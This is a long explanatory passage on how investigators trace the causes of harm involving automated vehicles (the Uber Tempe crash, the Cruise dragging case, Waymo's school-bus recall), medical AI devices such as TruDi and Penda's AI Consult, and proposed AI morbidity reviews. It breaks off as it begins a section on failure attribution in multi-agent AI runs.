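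The method fails when any of these conditions is missing. Mayo's counts would not have changed if a program had kept running but outlined the wrong organ, and Cook and colleagues rely on staff to spot and report such errors. The robotaxi company Waymo counts crashes, which takes a great many miles when the crashes that matter most are rare. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, adds that average scores can hide rare but severe failures, and that monitoring does little to protect people if warnings come too late to act on. A missed lung tumour combines all of these difficulties because it is rare, the patient may not find out for months, and by then the tumour may be much harder to treat.

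## Investigating crashes and traffic violations by automated vehicles

People usually notice a car crash at once, so an investigation can start within hours. How long it takes depends largely on what the car recorded. Traffic violations that don't lead to a collision are harder to investigate, because often nobody knows about them unless a camera was running.

### What a crash recorder leaves out

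Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of measurements when the car senses an impact. A typical American one records the speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before impact. It also records seat-belt use, airbag timing and the change in speed during the impact. An investigator can use this data to tell whether a human driver was speeding or braked too late. In the wet-road collision, an investigator could tell from it that the car slowed sharply, but not that a network had mistaken a reflection for a person.

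An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Traditionally, it decides in stages how to respond to a situation, such as a cyclist about to turn across its path.

| Stage | Correct result | Error that could cause a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | There is an object 40 metres ahead | The software detects nothing |
| Classification | It is a cyclist | The software labels it a parked car |
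| Prediction | It will enter the car's lane in two seconds | The software expects it to go straight on |
| Planning | Slow down and let it pass | The software chooses to overtake |

All four errors would leave much the same trace in a conventional recorder. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of the run that includes the result of every stage.

Two US agencies investigate such cases. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and recommends changes, but cannot order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA requested the exact software version for each incident, video from 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, and any video of remote workers helping the car. It also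 requested the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, synchronised with the video. Waymo had to explain each decision, with extra views of perception or planning if the video did not make the car's behaviour clear. A company that fails to answer such a letter risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had logged the output of each stage of its driving software, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the log in its final report to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

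| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
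| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path | Began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Began to slow and sounded an alert |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as a new object. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally detected the danger, it waited one second before braking, because engineers had added a delay to prevent false alarms from causing hard stops.

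With a complete run record, the NTSB could answer the technical question fairly quickly, and it outlined this sequence in a preliminary report 67 days after the crash. The final report took 20 months. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists other subjects of the investigation, including Uber's testing procedures, its supervision of the safety driver, its safety culture and government policy on testing. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

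Engineers could not tell from the log why a network labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but they could still make the system safer by keeping an object's history when its label changes and removing the delay. Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its own software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

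### The Cruise dragging case

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to review the technical causes. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as programmed, instead of staying put. One side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but did not classify or track them. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

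Cruise recalled 950 cars in November, five weeks after the crash, to change how the software responds to such collisions. California's motor vehicle department said that Cruise initially showed it footage ending before the dragging, and that it received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging. The video showed plainly what had happened, so poor disclosure caused the regulators' 11-day delay, not missing records or a neural network that nobody could interpret.

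### How Waymo found the first cause

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, driverless Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of its software. The cars are designed not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the car on.

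| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the August release widely |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in such events, find the cause and develop a fix |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release the fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
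| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

At most 38 days passed between the first known event and the decision to release a fix, including the time engineers spent writing it. Installing it on every car took another 18 days.

Readable intermediate steps probably did a lot to speed up the diagnosis. The software contained an explicit judgment that the car was obstructing another vehicle, separate from its detection of the bus. If engineers had seen only the input camera images and output steering commands, they might have suspected that the car failed to recognise the bus or its lights. They could then have spent weeks retraining the perception network on more pictures of school buses, even though the car had recognised in these cases that it should yield. Waymo has not described how it searched for the fault, so this is an inference from the cause it found.

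The repair did not require a full account of the prediction network either. Waymo has not explained publicly why the new predictions caused the software to classify cars as being in the way. It changed the software's priorities so that staying stopped for a bus now outranks keeping out of other vehicles' way. Waymo says the obstruction rule predated the August release and had not caused such behaviour before. A search through past versions would therefore have led to the change in prediction rather than to the rule that needed correcting.

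A separate Waymo recall shows the same advantage. According to NHTSA (2026), on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Because the record separated what the car detected from what it decided to do, Waymo knew that better flood detection alone would not solve the problem. That same day it restricted where and when its cars could drive, and four days later it decided on a recall.

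### How outsiders noticed

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected that one of its cars had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its other side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists no other incidents at that point, but the agency considered earlier ones very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

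The Atlanta news led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own bus recordings. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district had the recordings because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers, according to School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

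In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that Austin produced most of the reports because it had these cameras, whereas Atlanta depended on bystanders. He therefore suggests that school districts consider installing them when robotaxis arrive. The number of known violations depends on a city's cameras as well as on the cars, so Austin's longer list does not show that Waymo drove worse there.

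Regulators were also slow to learn about the repair. On 24 November, a week after Waymo finished installing the fix, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether a fix existed. The email, Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), also asked whether Waymo would file a recall and whether it had stopped driving at school times, as the district had requested.

### Violations after the fix

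The district had made this request in a letter dated 20 November. By then it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) cites these five as proof that the updates were not working as intended or as quickly as required.

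They prove only the second point. The district's 19 videos end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The district could have settled this in minutes with a provenance record of each car's software version, but it had only its videos.

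Later violations are better evidence. A district official told Fox Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*, that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute while children were boarding. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

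In a later case described by the NTSB, a Waymo car with nobody inside met an oncoming school bus on a four-lane road in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, but nobody crashed.

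NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) established this sequence 50 days after the incident. The question and answer were in plain words, so investigators could see where the wrong information came from without interpreting a neural network. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account does not explain why the software needed to ask, what the worker could see, or why the answer was wrong. The worker might have had a poor view, seen a delayed picture or received an unclear question, and each problem would need a different remedy. In December, NHTSA did not ask Waymo for the location of its remote workers or any delay in the connection, but it requested both when it later questioned the company about a car that had hit a child in Santa Monica.

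The public also doesn't know how many other violations involved remote workers. US Senator Ed Markey complained in a letter to Waymo's two chief executives that companies had disclosed little about how often remote staff guide their cars (Markey, 2026). Waymo replied that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time and that they advise the cars but don't drive them, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

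The Atlanta incident may have had another cause. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that, according to Waymo, the car could not see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign.

| Incident | What went wrong | Would the November fix have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered by the recall | The software calculated that the car was in the way | Yes, if the fix works as described |
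| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | The car could not see the lights or stop sign, according to Waymo | Not by changing priorities alone |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave a wrong answer | Not by changing priorities alone |

From the bus, these cases look much the same, because the car slows down or stops and then passes. Even if Waymo correctly diagnosed and repaired one cause, violations from other causes would continue. The November release also contained other improvements around school buses, which makes it even harder to judge the main repair by the number of later violations. Someone has to establish the cause of each violation. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the company was doing this for every event, according to SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*.

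### Why the counts disagree

The district counted every illegal pass on its videos, for a total of 19 violations up to mid-November. Waymo's recall report listed 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, including only those the company attributed to the fault in the recall. At least seven of the district's cases therefore fall outside Waymo's figure. They may have had other causes or led to no citation. The district has also said its violations go back to the first week of classes in August. Any that happened then probably had another cause, because most cars did not have the new release until mid-September.

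By mid-January 2026 the district's total was 24, according to School Transportation News, although Education Week (2026) gives 23 for later that month. Taking the higher figure, five violations followed the first 19. Allowing for holidays, Austin's schools were open for roughly five and a half weeks between the end of the installation and mid-January. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, one would expect λ = 8.25 violations in that time. If they occur independently, the probability of five or fewer is

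P(X ≤ 5) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁵/5!) ≈ 17%

So a drop of this size could easily be due to chance. Given these numbers, the fix may have removed about half of the violations or none of them.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether Waymo's fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. In the Austin figures, by contrast, 19 of 24 violations came before the installation was finished, so NHTSA must have counted incidents from other places, later months or Waymo's own files.

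Even if a large majority of the incidents came after the fix, that would not show that the fix had failed. The faulty release was in use for about three months, but nearly a year passed between the end of the installation and the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole year, it includes roughly three times as many school weeks after the fix as before it. The weekly rate could then have fallen by more than half, and most incidents would still have come after the fix. An increase in Waymo's mileage would also raise the share of later incidents.

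NHTSA requested data in December 2025 on how often each Waymo car meets a stopped school bus, but the figures are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has also kept the total number of incidents confidential. In the Santa Monica inquiry, the public copy of Waymo's reply contains NHTSA's questions with the answers removed. This secrecy need not slow NHTSA, which can read the full replies, but it prevents outside researchers from checking NHTSA's or Waymo's conclusions.

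Koopman estimates that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus laws, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Waymo told The Independent that its performance around school buses had improved materially and that it aims to do better than human drivers. It also says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

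### Reducing the risk before the cause is known

Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused and said in December that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Like switching off the automatic brake, a pause would have worked whatever the cause. But it would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours, and if they crash less often than human drivers, some passengers would have been less safe in the cars that replaced them. Koopman mentions two milder options: putting safety drivers in the cars, or using online bus-tracking software to steer the cars away from buses. The case for such measures grew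 stronger after 1 December, when it was clear that violations could still happen with the fix installed.

### When a pedal record is enough

Some investigations depend mainly on whether the software or the driver was in control. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In July 2026 the NTSB confirmed that the driver had overridden the system in a fatal crash, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash*. Investigators could establish this from a record of the pedals, without knowing what the network had detected or predicted. NHTSA is also investigating the crash.

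A pedal record does not always settle what was at fault. In April 2019, a Tesla using an earlier system, Autopilot, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot should still have warned the driver, and to show this they needed to know what the car had detected.

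Tesla told them that it did not have the detailed Autopilot data. An expert for the victims' side then examined the car's computer and found signs that it had sent crash data to Tesla within minutes of the collision. Tesla eventually found the data on its own servers. Its lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had not tried to hide anything. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, and Tesla said it would appeal. The victims' side had spent years without data that Tesla had held since the day of the crash.

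Some crash data never reaches the manufacturer. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data automatically from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to US police. A car may also be unable to send data because it has no mobile connection or its antenna is damaged. In 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted some crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

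Tesla has also opposed the publication of details it gives NHTSA, such as the software version and a description of each crash. It argues that competitors could use them to judge how well each version works. This commercial concern is plausible, but independent researchers would need the same details to tell whether an update had reduced crashes.

### Software that learns the whole task at once

The Uber and Waymo investigations relied on modular software, in which separate programs detect, predict and plan. Many developers are moving to end-to-end driving, in which one large trained network turns camera images directly into a planned path or into steering and braking. Tesla said in 2024 that such a network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its system for city streets.

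Koopman expects end-to-end systems to have trouble with school buses, because the situation is fairly rare and has its own rules. For example, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He does not claim that this caused Waymo's violations, and the first cause Waymo found was different.

End-to-end software has advantages. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on driving software, has argued that no one can define a good interface between perception and planning. A driver can tell whether birds beside the road are about to cross or have settled down, but a list of objects and positions may leave that out. The planning part of an end-to-end network can use any detail in the image, so the network may make fewer mistakes, even if each one takes longer to explain.

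Elluswamy also disputes that such a network has to be a black box. He says Tesla's can produce intermediate outputs that people can read, including other road users, traffic signals, descriptions in words and a three-dimensional map of the occupied space around the car. Tesla can also test a new version of the network on past failures in a simulator. Waymo trains its system as a whole but keeps explicit objects and road features between the stages, alongside information that people can't read. It argues that this makes the car's behaviour easier to check.

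Readable outputs from an end-to-end network are weaker evidence of why a car acted than the logs of a modular system. In a strictly modular car, perception turns an image x into a list of objects y = f(x), and the planner chooses an action a = g(y). If y contains no pedestrian, the planner cannot have braked for one. An end-to-end network turns the image into internal activations h, and calculates both the action a = g(h) and the readable list y = k(h) from them. The car may therefore brake because something in h resembles a pedestrian, even if y contains none. To find out what caused the braking, an investigator has to test the network, for instance by changing the part of h that represents the pedestrian and checking whether the car still brakes. The same applies to Waymo's mixed design, to the extent that its planner uses information outside the readable list.

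If the developer has stored the sensor data and the network, investigators can replay the incident with either design. They could remove the flashing lights from the Austin video, or move the bus a few metres, and see whether the car's plan changes. Choosing what to change is harder with the end-to-end design. An engineer can go almost directly to the right experiment if a log entry records that the car was obstructing a priority vehicle, but may otherwise have to try many alterations. The extra time this takes is unknown, because developers do not publish how long they take to diagnose comparable faults in the two kinds of system.

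## Investigating harm linked to medical AI

When a patient is harmed in a hospital, an investigator has to establish that there was an error before asking who or what made it. This is harder than in a robotaxi case, because the patient was often ill already and might have got worse even with perfect care. When a robotaxi drives past a school bus, people who watch the video can usually agree that it should have stopped.

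### Four possible causes

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had a HeartFlow analysis in January 2019. HeartFlow's software uses a scan to assess blood flow in the heart's arteries. The result was negative, but the patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported the case to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an injury. The company's own investigation then found that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly.

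When harm is linked to a medical AI device, the cause might be the patient's disease, a person's actions, the ordinary parts of the device, or its learned component. Investigators need different records to check each possibility.

| Possible cause | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|
| The patient's condition | Scans, test results and vital signs from before and after the event |
| The clinician or analyst | What the screen showed and when, whether the person opened it, and what they did next |
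| The ordinary parts of the device | Software version, settings, sensor readings, error logs, and the model of any attached instrument |
| The learned component | Its exact input and output, a saved copy of the model, and an expert's answer for the same input |

Several causes can combine to harm a patient. To test one, the investigator asks whether the patient would still have been harmed if that part had worked properly. For the learned component, they can run the scan through it again, compare the output with an expert's reading, and ask whether a correct output would have changed the treatment.

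### What 943 adverse event reports leave out

MAUDE is the FDA's public database of adverse events involving medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to it, along with malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Babic and colleagues collected 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI devices, and found that these reports were missing more information than reports on medical devices generally.

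| Missing information | AI devices | Devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |

The counts behind the 73% come to only 65%, but that is still well above 43%.

When a report omits the date of the event, nobody can tell from it which software version the device was running, or whether the event came before or after an update. Manufacturers can't always supply the missing information. DarioHealth, which makes a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, noted in one report that the user had refused to go through the problem with its staff.

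The categories are unreliable too. Reporters classed 91% of the events as malfunctions and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the Dario meter, but both reports indicate no link to the device. Some of the events classed as malfunctions involved user mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. But their table of reports by product type shows that any four devices can account for at most 82%, because the four most common types make up only 776 of the 943 reports. The reports are still heavily concentrated, with the Dario meter and a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes accounting for 63%. This doesn't mean that either product is especially bad, because the database doesn't record how often people use a device, and a careful manufacturer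 may report more.

The concentration also makes it risky to blame AI for the missing information. At the general rate of 21.9%, about 207 reports on AI devices would have lacked an event date, but 298 did. One company's reporting habits could explain the difference of about 90, since DarioHealth's meter alone accounts for 275 reports.

The study provides good evidence of missing records but almost none that opaque models slow investigations. A form with no date is just as unhelpful when the device runs on a readable formula. Many of the microbe system's errors seem to come from gaps in its library of known profiles, which a person can look up.

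Some faults can't appear in such a database because they don't show up in any single patient. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives ten patients an 80% chance and only three have the disease, the scores are probably wrong, because correct scores would produce three or fewer cases less than 0.1% of the time. To see this, someone has to wait for the outcomes and look at the ten cases together, whereas MAUDE receives events one at a time. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance.

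### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because a manufacturer has decided that something needs correcting. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, at a median of 458 days after the FDA authorised them. That median doesn't measure how long faults took to detect, because a fault may have been present from the first day or introduced by a later update.

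One result suggests a link between poor records and recalls, but it is inconclusive. At any given time, the estimated risk of recall was about three times as high for devices with a safety report coded as "insufficient information" as for devices without one. The 95% credible interval for this ratio runs from 0.90 to 12.87, so the data are compatible with no effect. The researchers recorded whether such a report existed by August 2024, but not whether it came before the recall, so some of the reports may have resulted from the recall.

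The clearest difference was that devices combining software with hardware had more than four times as much risk as software sold on its own. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 75% of the recalls to software. Their examples include programs that flipped images or brought up another patient's scan. Faults like these can occur in any medical software, so a recall of an AI device is weak evidence that its model failed.

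### The TruDi surgical navigation system

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In the roughly three years TruDi had been on the market before then, the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then the FDA has received at least 100, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026. All of these reports are unconfirmed.

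The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people. In most cases, TruDi allegedly misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two more patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies this. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

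Reports rose about ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in roughly four years). To work out whether reports per operation also rose, an investigator would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. If that number grew from 1,000 to 10,000 a year (invented figures), the rate would have fallen slightly, from 2.7 to 2.5 reports per 1,000 operations.

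People's readiness to report problems may also have changed. In September 2023 Acclarent wrote to customers about a fault in TruDi and asked them to report problems with the affected equipment. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, while other incidents go unreported. A ninefold rise is still a good reason to investigate. But even a proven rise per operation would not show that the AI was responsible, because other parts of the system changed too.

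FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes the fault behind that letter. With software version 2.3.1 and two models of curette (a scraping instrument), the screen showed the tip of the curette in the wrong place. The FDA attributed the fault to a software design change, and Acclarent corrected it in version 2.3.2. The notice does not mention machine learning, but it warns of leaking cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull, which are among the injuries in the reports. A surgeon who knew only that an AI-assisted system had shown the wrong position could easily have blamed the AI. Both lawsuits concern operations to widen a sinus with a balloon, so this fault may be unrelated to them.

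TruDi locates instruments with a magnetic field, according to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics. The field induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the system uses that current to calculate the tip's position. The screen shows the tip on a CT or MR scan that staff have aligned with the patient's head. Acclarent has said that the machine learning has a different task, which is to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

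A wrong tip position therefore points first to a fault in the magnetic tracking or the alignment, and a wrongly marked artery to one in the learned component. But a software release that adds AI features can accidentally break the tracking code. Adding AI would then have caused the harm even though the model worked properly.

To tell these apart, an investigator would need:

1. the software version, the instrument, and the AI features in use
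2. the patient's scan and its alignment with the head
3. the tip positions that TruDi calculated during the operation
4. the anatomy and path that it displayed
5. a scan from after the injury, showing where the damage was

If the damage is much more than 2 mm, TruDi's intended accuracy, from the recorded tip position, the investigator would check the tracking and alignment. If the positions match, an expert would outline the arteries on the original scan so that the investigator could compare them with what the AI marked. If the AI was also right, the remaining possible causes are the surgeon's decisions and the patient's anatomy. None of these steps requires reading the model's weights. The position data would also be easy to store, because TruDi updates the position ten times a second and the 36,000 positions from an hour of surgery would fit in a few megabytes.

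Some of these records may not exist for the two patients who had strokes. According to the FDA summary, TruDi's second version did not support archiving patient data, and the third version introduced it. The FDA cleared the third version in July 2023, after both operations, which took place in June 2022 and May 2023. Unless the older version kept some other log or somebody recorded the screen, investigators may be unable to recover what the surgeon saw.

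A lawyer for one patient told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not check this because a protective order keeps the records from the public. If the lawyer is right, the display may have shown the instrument or the artery in the wrong place, or the surgeon may have misread an accurate display.

Manufacturers can sometimes distinguish between such causes themselves. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but declined to explain each one fully, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

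### Alerts that a clinician may never have seen

Even a complete record of a model's output doesn't show what the clinician did with it. In early 2025 Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave about half its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for optional advice and red for serious problems. Clinicians are supposed to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits and reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

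During the first weeks, a clinician with access to AI Consult saw an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels. The tool produced several red alerts that recommended rechecking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. The infant died. Investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements and red alerts did not always appear.

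The reviewers judged that the model had given advice that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm, but they had no record of whether the alerts appeared or how the clinician responded. If the alerts never appeared, engineers would need to repair the display. If the clinician closed them unread, the design or the number of alerts might be at fault. If the clinician read them and disagreed, Penda would need to know why. Logging when each alert appeared and when the clinician clicked on it would have shown whether the display had failed, although a click doesn't prove that anyone read the text.

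In a second death in the study, it was easier to establish whether the clinician had seen the AI's alerts. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The software was running in the background for comparison and logged several red alerts. Investigators knew the clinician had not seen them because the software never displayed alerts to that group.

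At the start of the study, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician had the tool, so many clinicians who had it were probably not seeing the alerts or not acting on them. After Penda improved the software and coached its staff, the share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. It is therefore quite plausible that the infant's clinician never saw the alerts, but study-wide averages cannot establish what happened in one visit.

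### Reviewing AI failures like deaths in surgery

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where staff reconstruct a death or complication to learn from it rather than to assign blame. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose similar reviews for harm and near misses involving AI. When someone notices a problem, a clinician fills in a standard form and staff preserve the evidence. A panel with varied expertise then reviews the case, and the hospital makes a named person responsible for the corrective action.

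| Who supplies it | What the review would record |
|---|---|
| Clinician | Case title, source of the report, setting, AI tool, user's role, clinical context, input, output, the safe output that the clinician expected, observed failure, potential harm, supporting literature |
| Investigator | Owner of the tool, approved use, actual use, deployment status, model version and configuration, origin and completeness of the data, available logs, whether monitoring should have caught the problem, who can correct it, weaknesses in the hospital's controls |

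The division of labour is sensible, because a busy clinician can copy a prompt and an answer but can't be expected to find out the model version. If the version or the logs are unavailable, the panel still reviews the case and treats the gap as a possible weakness to correct. Such a review could have made tracking acknowledgements a corrective action in Nairobi, though it could not have recovered the missing acknowledgement.

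The panel sorts each case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. In one test case, a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks for more methotrexate, a drug that such patients take once a week. The label on her bottle lists a daily dose, and her records give no schedule. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 recommended a refill to be taken daily, which could have killed her. The trigger was the incomplete record and the wrong label, and the mechanism was that the model followed the label. One proposed remedy is a fixed rule that checks how often a patient is to take methotrexate. A hospital could add this rule without knowing what inside the model led it to follow the label, but the rule would not catch a wrong label on another drug.

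Mui and colleagues tried the scheme on five such cases. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had helped to write the proposal. Reviewers who agreed only 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20, assuming the classifications are independent. No hospital has yet tested whether the reviews shorten diagnosis or prevent repeated failures. The reviews also depend on somebody suspecting that AI played a part. If a doctor follows plausible but wrong advice and the patient gets worse, the staff may attribute the decline to the disease.

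## Finding where a run by AI agents went wrong

In the Nairobi clinic, investigators had no log of whether a clinician had seen an alert. When a run by AI agents fails, investigators often have every message but still can't tell which one contains the mistake. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, writing code or handing part of the work to other agents. A mistake near the start may not show until the end, when many reasonable-looking steps already depend on it. A check along the way may also have failed to catch it. Researchers call the search for the responsible component and step "failure attribution".

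### The decisive step

Suppose a company asks a team of agents to pay three invoices from one supplier, for €1,800, €2,400 and €900.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Divides up the task and writes instructions for the others |
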